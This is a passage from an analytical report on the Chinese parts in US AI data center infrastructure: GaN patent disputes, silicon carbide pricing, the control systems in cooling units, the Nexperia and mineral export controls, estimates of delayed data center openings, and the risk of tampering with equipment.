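Infineon has had more success in Germany. A Munich court ruled in August 2025, June 2026 and early July 2026 that Innoscience had infringed three patents and one utility model, a simpler form of patent. The court banned the infringing products from the German market and awarded damages, according to Semiconductor Today. Innoscience said on June 19 that two of the court's rulings confirmed its current products were not covered by the patents at issue, according to TrendForce's *Innoscience’s Current Products are not Affected by Both Rulings* (2026). That statement came before the July ruling, so it doesn't show whether the July ruling affects those products.

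In China, Innoscience sued Infineon. On May 27, 2026, a court in Innoscience's home city of Suzhou found that Infineon had infringed two Innoscience patents. The court ordered Infineon to stop selling the disputed GaN products in mainland China and to pay 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. China's Supreme People's Court upheld the sales ban on June 12. Cao's *Chinese compound chip stocks surge after Supreme Court blocks Infineon* reports that shares in Chinese chipmakers jumped on the next trading day. Innoscience's shares rose 16.6%, according to Tom's Hardware.

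Tom's Hardware described the decision as the final word in the case, and Innoscience called it a final victory. Infineon disputed this, telling the patent news site ip fray that the supreme court had ruled only on a preliminary injunction, or temporary ban, and that the main case was continuing (*Infineon disputes Innoscience’s claim of “final Chinese GaN patent victory”*). Infineon added that the ban covered a small part of its GaN range, applied only in China and had "only a very limited impact" on its business.

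The timing supports Infineon's account. The supreme court ruled 16 days after the Suzhou judgment, which is very fast for a full appeal but normal for a review of a temporary ban. ip fray checked with patent litigation sources in China and reached the same conclusion, and MLex's *China's top court upholds injunction against Infineon in GaN dispute with Innoscience* also calls the injunction temporary. The injunction has still had some effect. According to an Innoscience press release, Infineon removed the products from display at a trade fair in China after mediators inspected its stand.

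*Infineon and InnoScience's GaN patent fight hardens market split* (Liu, 2026) cites sources familiar with the dispute who said the rulings were pushing the two companies into separate territories. The rulings do not fully separate them, since both can still sell some GaN chips in each other's home markets. But a server maker that wants to sell the same power supply everywhere now has a reason to design it to work with either company's chips. Such a design would also help if one country later restricted the other's chips for security reasons.

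### Price pressure in silicon carbide

Chinese competition has been harder on Western companies in silicon carbide than in gallium nitride. In early 2025, a sales director at a German equipment maker told Nikkei Asia (*Global tech industry braces for “China shock” in mature chips*) that a standard six-inch silicon carbide wafer from the American company Wolfspeed had cost $1,500 two years earlier, and that Chinese suppliers were now offering them for $500 or less. Prices may have changed since.

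Chinese companies had several advantages. The government had committed at least 688 billion yuan ($96 billion) to national chip funds since 2014, and US export controls did not cover most of the machines that make SiC. Some producers were willing to accept high costs to gain customers. Two executives told Nikkei Asia that some companies grew poor-quality eight-inch wafers and cut them down to six inches, because defects tend to collect near the edge. This wastes 44% of the wafer's area.

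AI developers gain little from the lower prices. A six-inch wafer has room for about 600 switches of 25 square millimeters each, so a price cut of $1,000 per wafer saves less than $2 per switch. That saving would matter to a carmaker, but it hardly matters in an AI rack that costs millions of dollars. The lower prices' effect on other producers is more important. Wolfspeed's share price fell by more than 96% from its 2021 peak, and the company went through bankruptcy proceedings in 2025. Japan's Rohm reported several quarterly losses in a row. If such companies cut back, buyers who want wafers from outside China will have fewer suppliers.

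Western chipmakers now also buy Chinese wafers. According to Nikkei Asia, the Chinese company TankeBlue is a key supplier to Infineon and charged about $800 per wafer. Infineon also buys from other wafer makers, so the origin of the wafer used for any particular chip is uncertain. For example, Infineon, a German company, designs and brands the switches in Megmeet's power shelf, but some of them may be made from Chinese wafers.

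## Cooling controllers

A liquid-cooled AI rack can overheat in about half a minute if its coolant stops losing heat, and within seconds if the coolant stops moving. Controllers built from mature-node chips prevent this by constantly adjusting pumps, valves and fans. Envicool, a Shenzhen company, has built a cooling unit to Google's specifications, but neither company has confirmed a sale. Little public information exists about who makes the motor drives and controllers inside Western-branded units.

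### From the processor to the outside air

Each processor sits under a cold plate, a metal block with coolant flowing through narrow channels inside it. Pipes called manifolds carry coolant up and down the rack. Quick-disconnect couplings join the manifolds to the server trays and seal themselves when a technician pulls a tray out. Fans cool the parts that have no cold plate. According to Orbis Electric's *Meeting NVIDIA at the Chiller-less Goal Line in 2026*, a rack of Nvidia's GB200 processors produces 132 kW of heat, of which liquid removes 115 kW and air 17 kW.

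The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. According to Nvidia, the coolant there passes its heat to the building's separate water loop. Thin metal plates keep the two liquids apart, so dirt from the building's pipes cannot clog the cold plates. A CDU from Trane Technologies (2026) also has filters that catch particles down to 25 micrometers.

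*Project Deschutes* (Kabbani, 2026) describes Google's CDU design, which removes 2 MW of heat with a flow of 500 gallons a minute, or about 32 kilograms a second. At that flow, water warms by about 15°C as it passes through the racks. One unit could serve 17 GB200 racks, and a site with 100 MW of these racks would need about 44 units plus spares. Each unit uses 74 kW, less than 4% of the heat it removes.

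The building's water then goes to chillers or dry coolers. A chiller has a compressor, like a refrigerator, and can make water colder than the outdoor air. A dry cooler only blows air over pipes, so the water always stays a few degrees warmer than the air. Patel and colleagues found air-cooled chillers to be the most common type of cooling in large modern data centers. Warmer coolant reduces the need for chillers. Nvidia's Rubin systems use coolant at 45°C, according to *Nvidia's direct-to-chip liquid cooling is a sustainability and a performance win* (Hale, 2026). Google's CDU can bring the coolant to within 3°C of the building's water, so the building's water could be as warm as 42°C. If a dry cooler can cool the water to within 7°C of the air temperature, it would be enough on its own until the air reached 35°C.

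Buildings without a water loop need another design. *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026) describes a Google system that stands beside a rack, takes up to 60 kW of heat from the rack's coolant and blows the heat into the room, where the existing air conditioning removes it.

### The control loop

Sensors in a CDU measure the coolant's temperature and flow, and the pressure difference between the pipes to and from the racks. A controller compares the readings with their targets. It typically adjusts the pumps to hold the pressure difference steady and a valve on the building's side to hold the temperature steady. Coolant that is too warm overheats the processors, and coolant that is too cold can make moisture condense on the electronics.

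The manual for a small CDU from Vertiv (2024) describes two standard methods of control. The simpler one calculates the change in the valve's position as

u(t) = Kp × e(t) + Ki × ∫ e dt

Here e is the error, the gap between the measured temperature and its target, and Kp and Ki are settings that engineers tune for each installation. Suppose the coolant should be at 40°C but is at 42°C. If Kp is 5 percentage points per degree and Ki is 0.5 points per degree per second, the controller opens the valve by 10 points at once and by another point each second while the error stays at 2°C. The second method adds a term for how fast the error is changing.

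Strong controller settings correct errors quickly but can make the temperature swing, because each adjustment takes effect late. In a rack loop that holds 50 kilograms of water and removes 115 kW with a 15°C rise, the water takes about 27 seconds to go around once.

A variable-speed drive runs each pump. Like a double-conversion UPS, it converts AC to DC and back to AC, but it can vary the output frequency, which controls the motor's speed. In a closed loop, a pump's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed. At 80% speed, it moves about 80% as much water but uses about half the power. The fans of dry coolers and many chillers have similar drives.

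The CDU exchanges data with the building management system, the software that supervises cooling and other equipment across the site. This software can send the CDU new targets and collect its readings and alarms. Trane's unit supports several standard protocols for this, including Modbus and BACnet, which are common in factories and large buildings.

| Part | Mature-node chips it uses |
|---|---|
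| Temperature, flow, pressure and leak sensors | Amplifiers and analog-to-digital converters, which turn the signals into numbers |
| Main controller | A microcontroller and memory |
| Pump and fan drives | Power switches, gate drivers, current sensors and a microcontroller |
| Motorized valves | A small motor driver, often with its own microcontroller |
| Link to the building management system | Communication chips, and isolators that protect the controller from electrical faults |

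Chip distributors publish designs that show how these parts fit together. Arrow's *Cooling Distribution Unit Solution* (2026) uses a microcontroller from the Dutch company NXP, plus one NXP chip to read the sensors and another to operate the valves and pumps. *Implementing Efficient Motor Control and Sensing for AI Data Centre Liquid Cooling* (Cording, 2026) recommends a Texas Instruments microcontroller and gallium nitride switches rated for 100 volts for the pump drive. Those switches would suit pumps that run on a rack's 48-volt supply, but a pump on 480 volts needs switches rated for about 1,200 volts. Both designs advertise chips that the distributors sell, so they show which chips a CDU maker could use but are not evidence of which ones the leading brands use.

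### How little time there is

If a loop stops losing heat while its pumps keep running, the time until it reaches a given temperature is

time = mass × specific heat × temperature rise ÷ power

For 50 kilograms of water in a 130 kW rack's loop and a rise of 20°C, this gives 50 × 4,186 × 20 ÷ 130,000, or about 32 seconds. Only 115 kW of a GB200 rack's heat goes into the liquid, which would lengthen the time to about 36 seconds. Larger pipes would hold more water and lengthen it further.

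A pump failure leaves less time, because only the cold plates and the water already inside them can absorb heat. Take a 1,000-watt processor under a plate with 500 grams of copper and 50 grams of water. The copper and water absorb about 400 joules per degree, so they warm by 2.5°C every second and use up a 20°C margin in eight seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. By this estimate, that would happen only to a chip already within two or three degrees of its limit, and Vertiv has an interest in the warning because it sells backup power. But Bruno Berti of NTT Global Data Centers, a data center operator, also says in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* that liquid cooling leaves much less time than air cooling to deal with a stoppage.

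Even a brief power failure can therefore matter. Vertiv reports that most liquid cooling systems have no dedicated backup power. The pumps would need little stored energy, since Google's 74 kW unit would use about 6 kWh in five minutes. Chillers use far more power, so some sites store cold water instead. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends tanks on both the rack side and the building side. A tank would need about 14 tons of water to absorb 2 MW of heat for five minutes while warming by 10°C.

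### What limits the damage

To protect itself, a hot processor first slows down, which reduces its heat, and then shuts off if its temperature keeps rising. If all the processors in the 130 kW example cut their power by half, the 32 seconds would become 64. Vertiv cautions that memory, voltage regulators and storage may lack the same protection and can be harmed as heat builds up.

Slowing down protects the hardware but may still disrupt the work. Processors that train a model together have to wait for the slowest one, so a fault in one CDU could delay a training run across a much larger part of the site.

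Backup parts cover many mechanical failures. In a larger CDU from Vertiv (2025), each pump has its own motor and drive, a valve that prevents backward flow when the pump is off, and shutoff valves that let technicians work on it while the others run. Trane's unit can switch to a second power feed, and a supercapacitor powers the controller during the switch so it doesn't have to restart. Trane Technologies also sells a 10 MW system with sensors in sets of three, which would let the controller ignore one that disagrees with the other two.

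Such equipment has been reliable so far. According to StorageReview's *Inside Google's Plan to Deliver 1MW Racks and Cool Them Too*, Google's CDUs have been available 99.999% of the time since 2020. That is equivalent to about five minutes of downtime a year. NTT has nearly 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity in operation and had seen no major failures when Berti spoke to DCD.

If the network fails or the building management system goes offline, a well-designed CDU keeps regulating itself to its last targets, and staff can use the panel on the cabinet. The CDU maker Aeons uses pumps from the Danish company Grundfos with built-in drives that can divide the work among up to six pumps without a central controller.

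None of these protections helps much if every pump receives the same wrong command, whether from a software fault or an attacker who gets in through the network link. Spare pumps are most useful when they can keep running without the main controller.

### Chinese suppliers

Chinese companies seem to be stronger in simple parts than in complete CDUs, but the evidence comes from Southeast Asia. Matty Zhao of Bank of America Securities said that non-Chinese brands dominate CDUs and quick-disconnect couplings there, while Chinese suppliers play a major role in manifolds and rack-side piping. KrASIA republished her remarks from Nikkei Asia. There appear to be no comparable public figures for the United States.

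The large reported US orders went to Western companies. LiquidStack, an American manufacturer, won an order from a US data center operator for coolant distribution units (CDUs) with 300 MW of capacity, according to Converge Digest's *LiquidStack Lands 300-MW CDU Order* (2026). Munters, a Swedish company, won an order worth about $200 million that includes CDUs and air-cooling units, with deliveries from early 2027, according to Refindustry's *Munters wins US AI cooling order worth SEK 2.0 billion*. Neither report names the customer.

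Envicool is the Chinese company closest to a large US sale. At an industry conference in October 2025, it displayed a CDU built to Google's design. But Kabbani reports that seven other companies, including Vertiv and Taiwan's Delta, also showed prototypes. Google has published the specifications so that any manufacturer can build the unit and try to qualify.

Reuters' *Google in talks with China's Envicool, others to buy data centre cooling* (March 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a Google purchasing team had visited China and met Envicool because of a shortage of parts. Reuters also cited a Goldman Sachs report that described orders from Google as potential. Google and Envicool did not reply to Reuters. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that Envicool's securities office had told Chinese media it did not know the details of customers or progress.

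Envicool's half-year report, published in August, does not confirm a sale either. All the data center customers it names are Chinese, including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. It warns that expansion abroad and the start of volume production for foreign customers remain uncertain. The report also says that Nvidia lists Envicool's quick-disconnect couplings among its partners' products, but as with Innoscience's power chips, being listed does not mean they have been ordered.

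Envicool's revenue from outside China rose 71% from a year earlier to 444 million yuan, or about $65 million, in the first half of 2026. Its direct sales to America cannot have exceeded that amount, which covers all foreign countries and all products, including cooling for battery storage. JPMorgan expects the world market for AI server liquid cooling to exceed $17 billion this year, according to Reuters, so Envicool's direct foreign sales were equal to less than 1% of half a year's market. Its foreign revenue may not include parts that other companies in China bought from Envicool and exported inside their own products.

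The company has good reason to keep trying to sell abroad, where its gross margin was 48%, compared with 21% in China. Reuters reports that it is building facilities in Thailand and the United States.

Reuters names Lingyi iTech, Feilong Auto Components and the computer maker Lenovo as other leading Chinese suppliers of liquid cooling equipment, but reports no confirmed sales by them to US cloud companies. At a trade fair in Frankfurt in May 2026, INVT, a Shenzhen company that also makes motor drives, promoted a CDU that fits inside a rack (INVT, 2026). It announced no American customers. Google's main Asian suppliers of such parts are Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, Auras and Delta.

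### Drives and controllers in Western-branded units

A chiller or CDU sold under a Western brand may contain Chinese parts. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that large manufacturers often make their own chiller compressors and heat exchangers, while fans and motors come largely from abroad, with Germany, China and Japan the leading sources.

The origin of the drives and controllers is less clear. There appears to be no public breakdown by country or manufacturer for either CDUs or chillers. A drive's brand does not identify where it was made, because large European manufacturers such as ABB, Danfoss and Siemens also have factories in China. Vertiv opened a manufacturing base in Suzhou in December 2025, in a region with many suppliers of pumps, valves and heat exchangers, but that does not show where it makes equipment for American customers.

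Without such data, it matters how easily an owner could replace each part. Manifolds and pipes contain no chips, and many metalworking companies could make them, but a data center would still have to test them for leaks and cleanliness. A separate drive is also fairly easy to replace, because a standard motor works with drives from several manufacturers once a technician enters the right settings. In Trane's 10 MW system, the drive is part of the pump, so the owner might have to replace both. As in a UPS, the main controller is the hardest part to replace, because engineers would have to adapt and retest its control program.

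## What happens if Chinese supply is interrupted

If Chinese deliveries stopped, existing AI data centers would keep running, but a single missing part could keep a new one from opening. The delay could last weeks for a common chip and more than two years for a large transformer. China cut off a supply of cheap chips in October 2025, and its suspended export controls on gallium and battery materials could return in January 2027. A forecast that nearly half of the US data centers planned for 2026 would open late or not at all covers every cause of delay, and the firm behind it did not estimate how much came from equipment, although people often cite the forecast as evidence of dependence on China.

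### Operating sites and planned sites

The owner of an operating site would lose access to spare parts, equipment for expansions and the manufacturer's repair service, and most of the effects would build up slowly. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment has about 18,200 power supply units of 5.5 kW. If 1% of them fail each year, staff replace three or four a week, and a stock of 100 spares lasts between six and seven months. In the year after the spares ran out, the site would lose at most about 1 MW of capacity.

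Failures of large equipment are rarer but matter more, because a site that cannot replace a failed substation transformer has used up its reserve.

A new site needs equipment at every stage of the power chain, but a shortage at one stage can affect more of the site than a shortage at another. In the Argonne design, each 2.5 MW block has its own transformer and UPS modules, so if the equipment for four of the 40 blocks is missing, the other 36 can still open. If the substation transformers are missing, none of the blocks can draw power from the grid.

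Waiting is expensive because the processors may already have arrived. A 100 MW site holds about 750 GB200 racks. At an assumed $3 million per rack, more than $2 billion of equipment would sit idle and lose value as newer processors came out.

### How long a delay would last

A simple model gives the length of the gap in supply:

gap = time to qualify and obtain a substitute − time that stocks last

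Suppose a manufacturer has 12 weeks' stock of a Chinese-made chip when supply stops, and needs 26 weeks to test a replacement, adapt the firmware and receive the first delivery. After the stock runs out, it will spend 14 weeks unable to finish any device that uses the chip.

| Case | Stocks last | Substitute takes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip from a single supplier | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 14 weeks |
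| Same chip, but half the supply continues | 24 weeks | 26 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Same chip, but the manufacturer needs 4 weeks to discover that it is Chinese | 12 weeks | 30 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Same chip, with a second supplier already approved | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | None |
| Large transformer, due from a Chinese factory in 20 weeks | No stock | 128 weeks | 108 weeks |

Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so they rarely have any in stock. If Chinese supply is interrupted, a buyer loses a delivery that was 20 weeks away and has to wait behind another factory's existing customers. This delays only the site that ordered the transformer, whereas a missing chip can stop production of a power supply or cooling unit that dozens of sites are waiting for.

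The delay in opening can be shorter than the gap. If a site does not need the device for another ten weeks, a 14-week gap delays the opening by only four. When several parts are missing, the one with the longest gap sets the opening date.

The model assumes that other buyers will order as usual, but they may not. When companies fear a shortage, they order more than they need, which empties distributors' shelves and lengthens the wait for substitutes. A supply gap of a few weeks could then last much longer.

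### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips such as single transistors, diodes and parts that protect circuits from static electricity. Before the dispute, Nexperia fabricated chips on wafers in Europe and sent about 70% of them to China for packaging, according to Evertiq's *Critical Nexperia chip supply from China to be reinstated* (2025). Plants in Malaysia and the Philippines packaged the rest.

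On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took temporary control of Nexperia, citing serious governance shortcomings. It wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026). A Dutch court also removed Wingtech's founder as Nexperia's chief executive. From October 4, China blocked exports of Nexperia chips.

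The effects reached car factories within weeks. Honda temporarily stopped production at plants in China and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*. The chips are cheap, but a car's electronics don't work without them, and carmakers have to test a replacement before they can use it.

China announced the first exemptions on November 1 (Crellin, 2025, *China to exempt Nexperia chips from semiconductor export ban*). They covered goods that exporters declared to be for civilian use, and the Dutch government had promised in return to lift its emergency measures (van Gerven, 2025, *China to resume Nexperia chip exports as conflict cools*). The complete block had therefore lasted about a month.

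Supply remained disrupted after China eased its export block. In October, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese packaging plant, saying that the plant had not paid for them. That decision was now holding up chips that China had agreed to let out. Automotive Logistics' *Nexperia confirms ongoing supply chain disruption despite China’s relaxed export controls* reports that on November 14 the company was still warning of disruption.

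Since then, the two halves of the company have built separate supply chains. The Chinese unit declared itself independent and looked for Chinese wafers. In March 2026, it announced small batches of chips made from Chinese wafers and said it had delivered more than 11 billion chips in total since mid-October. In September, its head told Yicai Global that the Chinese supply chain was working again (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). According to Wingtech, as reported in Jacobs's *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*, the Dutch side planned to spend $300 million on its Malaysian plant and obtain 90% of its production outside China by mid-2026. It is unclear whether it reached that goal.

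The dispute over Nexperia continues, though the chip shortage has eased. By March 2026, China's commerce ministry was warning of another global shortage (ARY News, *China warns of global chip shortages as Nexperia dispute escalates again*, 2026). In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim. An Amsterdam court then placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

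The dispute is a rough test of the 26-week estimate. The Chinese unit began its search for wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so it needed up to five months to make small batches and up to a year to rebuild its supply. These chips were some of the simplest in the industry, and the unit already had a packaging plant and customers, so a microcontroller with its own firmware would probably take longer.

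Server power supplies, battery boards and cooling controllers use the same kinds of simple chip as cars, but the reported stoppages were in the car industry. Makers of AI equipment need fewer chips than carmakers and can pay far more for each one, so they could probably outbid carmakers for scarce stock. Paying more would not help if a particular chip had no tested substitute.

### China's controls on batteries and minerals

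On October 9, 2025, less than a week after it blocked Nexperia's exports, China announced controls on lithium batteries and the materials for making them. Exporters would have needed a government license from November 8. According to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*, the controls covered four groups of goods:

- lithium-ion batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram
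- cathode materials, including LFP, and the ingredients of nickel-based cathodes
- artificial graphite and graphite blends for the negative electrode
- equipment for making batteries and graphite materials

Ordinary LFP cells store less than 200 watt-hours per kilogram, below the 300 watt-hour limit, so the Chinese cells in most outdoor storage systems would not have needed a license. But a license would have been required for the cathode powder and graphite used to make such cells outside China. The controls would therefore have put the most pressure on the Korean and American companies whose new US factories are the main alternative to Chinese cells.

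A license requirement would still allow the exports that China approves. China could approve applications quickly, approve only some customers or delay its decisions. Even a slow approval could stop production at a cell factory that keeps only a few weeks' supply of cathode powder.

China suspended the controls on November 7, 2025, one day before they were due to start, as part of a trade truce with the United States. The suspension was originally due to end on November 10, 2026 (Lau, 2025, *China Suspends Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials*), but on November 9 China extended it to January 10, 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China extends export controls to lithium ion batteries and battery materials* also mentions older, separate controls on natural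 graphite and LFP cathode technology.

China has also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027. It imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to US restrictions on chip technology and suspended it in November 2025. Gallium matters most to the power chain because it is used in gallium nitride switches and China makes 99% of the world's primary supply, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Exporters of these minerals still need licenses, and China still prohibits sales for US military use.

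### The United States can interrupt supply too

American buyers can also lose access to Chinese equipment because of their own government's decisions. US tariffs and tax rules have already reduced Chinese battery imports, a trade ruling blocks some of Innoscience's older chips, and the August 2026 executive order restricts Chinese grid equipment. On November 25, the United States announced plans for a further 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China said it reserved the right to respond.

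Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, so a 20% tariff would raise the total by less than 2% even if all the equipment were Chinese. But a US import ban would create the same supply gap as a Chinese export ban, unless the government phased it in or exempted orders already placed.

Restrictions by either government can also lead the other to retaliate. China's gallium ban followed US chip restrictions, and in November 2026 China threatened countermeasures against new US limits on its use of AI chips in overseas data centers.

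### Are half of planned US data centers late?

The claim that half of the US data centers planned for 2026 would be delayed or canceled goes back to a Bloomberg article of April 1, 2026, about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Bloomberg drew on estimates from the research firm Sightline Climate, and other outlets were reporting the claim within days. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces this history and disputes the number.

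Sightline's original estimate differs from the popular version. Sightline Climate (2026) says that 30 to 50% of the *global* data center capacity planned for 2026 is unlikely to open before the end of the year. It does not say that developers will cancel that much. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline had counted only nine cancellations by the time of its February report. TechSpot (2026) nevertheless describes the estimate as the share of US projects that will be "delayed or canceled".

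*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reports that Sightline tracks 777 data centers larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. About 5 GW was under construction, and Sightline saw no construction for the other 11 GW. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity had slipped, and another 10% of projects had moved their opening dates. Based on that record, Sightline would not be surprised by a delay of 30 to 50%.

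The range is therefore an informed guess based on one earlier year, and it fits poorly with Sightline's own construction figures. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so almost none of the 11 GW without visible work in February should have been able to open by December, which would put the delayed share near 69%. Sightline's lower range makes sense only if it missed some construction already under way.

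Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which tracks sites with satellite images, report that a lot of capacity was under construction, including more than 5 GW in the United States for the two largest cloud companies alone. Over the previous six months, their forecasts had changed by only about 1% for data centers that North American cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for rented space. They argue that most of the "delayed" capacity came from early announcements of sites that were never going to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has a reason to criticize Sightline, but its explanation agrees with Sightline's own finding that delays are most common among smaller and newer developers.

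### How much of the delay comes from equipment

Sightline attributes the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but does not say how much each contributes. No published figure gives the share caused by equipment shortages, let alone by shortages of Chinese equipment.

Other sources disagree about the main cause. In a survey that Data Center World's *Construction under pressure* cites, 92% of senior data center professionals called grid constraints the biggest obstacle. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, citing Wood Mackenzie research from August 2026, also puts access to electricity first. But Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) calls shortages of supplies and labor the most common causes.

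These answers may describe different stages of a project. Developers usually can't start building without a grid connection. Once they start, they have already secured power but can still be delayed by late deliveries or a shortage of electricians. Wood Mackenzie finds that projects are more likely to finish once construction begins, partly because developers have secured their equipment by then. The categories also overlap, because a utility needs its own transformers and breakers to connect a new customer.

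Knuhtsen and colleagues describe three delayed projects in detail, and equipment plays a limited part in them:

- At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, late deliveries stretched the schedule for the first phase from four months to six. Installation problems then pushed it to ten or eleven.
- At Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, the company blamed permits, weather, construction and a redesign for new Nvidia hardware. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that a transformer explosion also contributed.
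- At an Oracle site in New Mexico, opposition and permit problems held up a gas pipeline. They now expect the site to open in 2029 instead of 2027.

Three cases chosen by one firm can't be used to estimate a national percentage, but they show that a project can have several problems at once. In such a project, ending the equipment shortage alone would not have prevented the delay.

Delays were also common before the current shortage. According to Goldman Sachs, only about 72% of US data centers due within a year have historically opened on time, and it expects about 60% to do so in the coming year. The drop of 12 percentage points is the combined effect of everything that has become worse, including grid queues, labor, equipment and local opposition. Chinese equipment was still arriving throughout this period, so the delays reflect a general shortage, not a Chinese cutoff.

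### What has happened since

By June, construction had begun on only half of the US capacity due in 2026, according to a Jefferies estimate reported by ServerNews. Sites that had not started by then had little chance of opening before the end of the year. Sightline, which renamed itself Currence in June, repeated its 30 to 50% figure in July with the same project counts (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*), so the July version adds no new evidence. Its founders also say that roughly half of all announced US capacity will never be built (Zou and Taylor, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*), but that figure includes projects planned for much later years.

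Data center construction has grown. In May, Goldman Sachs expected US developers to add about 13.7 GW in 2026, including 2.2 GW already open, up from 8.5 GW in 2025. Construction in the main US markets reached a record in the first half of the year, according to the real estate company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Local resistance has grown too. On July 14, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year, according to S&P Global (2026).

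By the end of 2026, many announced projects will probably have missed their dates, but developers will probably still have opened more capacity than in any earlier year.

### Would China use its leverage?

The main evidence that China would interrupt supply is that it has done so before. Its mineral controls helped push the United States to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Business Times. Its block on Nexperia's chips led to a Dutch concession in about six weeks. Both measures cost China little in lost sales because the goods were cheap compared with the products that depended on them. AI is also central to the rivalry between China and the United States, and China may see delays to American data centers as a fair response to limits on its own access to AI chips.

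Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research group, told Voice of America that China has extended its suspension of measures against the United States but kept its export control system. Chinese officials could restore the measures with a short notice, and a license system lets them single out particular buyers.

One reason China might not cut off supply is that a ban on exports of finished batteries would immediately hurt Chinese companies. They sold the United States about $12 billion of batteries in 2025, and some depend on exports because their home market is crowded. A ban can also disrupt factories inside China, as it did when Honda stopped production there for lack of Nexperia chips.

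A cutoff would also speed up the search for other suppliers. Governments and customers that had put off finding a second source because of the extra cost and effort would have to find one. Nexperia's Dutch side began planning for 90% non-Chinese production within about two months of the export block. Each cutoff would therefore reduce China's leverage the next time, while a threat it never carries out can remain effective for years.

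However, a government has less reason to save leverage that is already shrinking. If new US battery and transformer factories reach full output around 2028, a Chinese export ban would do more damage before then than afterward. China would have to weigh the benefit of acting early against the sales it could still make until then.

If China restricted supply, it would be more likely to slow or selectively license exports of gallium, graphite and LFP cathode material than to ban power equipment completely. China dominates production of these materials, earns relatively little from them and already has the legal rules in place to restrict their export. Transformers and breakers give it little leverage because it has a small direct share of US imports and its companies want the orders. Mature-node chips reach American data centers inside Mexican or Thai equipment, and it would be hard for China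 to cut them off without also hurting factories across Asia. A severe crisis, for example over Taiwan, could change China's calculation.

### Which stages take longest to replace

Published delivery times are available for transformers, breakers and switchgear. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a post from a data center services company, gives 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. The other times in the table are rough estimates because manufacturers seldom publish how long they need to test a substitute. They apply to one buyer who loses a Chinese product while other buyers keep theirs.

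| Equipment | Time to get a substitute | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Substation transformers and high-voltage breakers | 2.5 to 3 years | Waiting for a place in a factory's schedule |
| LFP cells for outdoor storage | 1 to 3 years | Bringing new cell factories to full output |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 10 to 18 months | Factory backlogs |
| Voltage regulators | 6 to 12 months | Redesigning and testing the processor's board, then waiting for the chips |
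| Server power supplies | 6 to 12 months | The server company's approval tests |
| UPS units | 6 to 9 months | Adapting the firmware to a new chip, or ordering from another maker |
| Coolant distribution units | 3 to 6 months | Testing the controller, pumps and couplings together |
| Busways, rack power strips and manifolds | 1 to 4 months | Manufacture and safety or leak tests |

The order of difficulty would change if many buyers lost their Chinese supply at once. China makes only a small share of the transformers the United States imports, so a complete stop would add relatively few orders to the queues in Korea and Mexico. Replacing Chinese LFP cells would be much harder, because US factories can make only a fraction of the cells the country installs.

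Developers also have more ways to do without a battery than without a transformer. A site with a firm grid connection can often open with only its UPS or rack batteries and limit how sharply its computing load changes. If a site lacks substation transformers, it can run on gas generators, but it then needs turbines, which are also scarce, and often other transformers.

Chips rank in the middle of the table only if the interruption affects a single product. A gallium cutoff would affect every maker of GaN switches outside China, and opening new sources of the metal takes years. Designers could return to silicon or silicon carbide in many power supplies, but the units would be larger and need another round of testing.

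## What tampering could do, and what has been found

There is no publicly confirmed case of sabotage of an AI data center through its power or cooling equipment. US government laboratories inspected about 30 inverters and found nothing malicious, and the best-documented dangerous flaws were in a Western brand of UPS. The risk is still real because many of these devices accept commands and new firmware over a network, and it depends more on control of that access than on where the chips were made.

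### What an attacker could do through each part

To do harm at a chosen moment, an attacker needs a part that can change its behavior and a way to send it a signal. Most parts in the power chain lack at least one of these. A battery cell, for example, cannot receive a command, as Emma Stewart of Idaho National Laboratory points out in *The Electrotech Stack at Risk* (2026), a panel discussion at FDD, a Washington research group.

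| Part | What an attacker would need | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Single transistor, capacitor or battery cell | Control of the factory | Make it fail early, but not on a chosen day |
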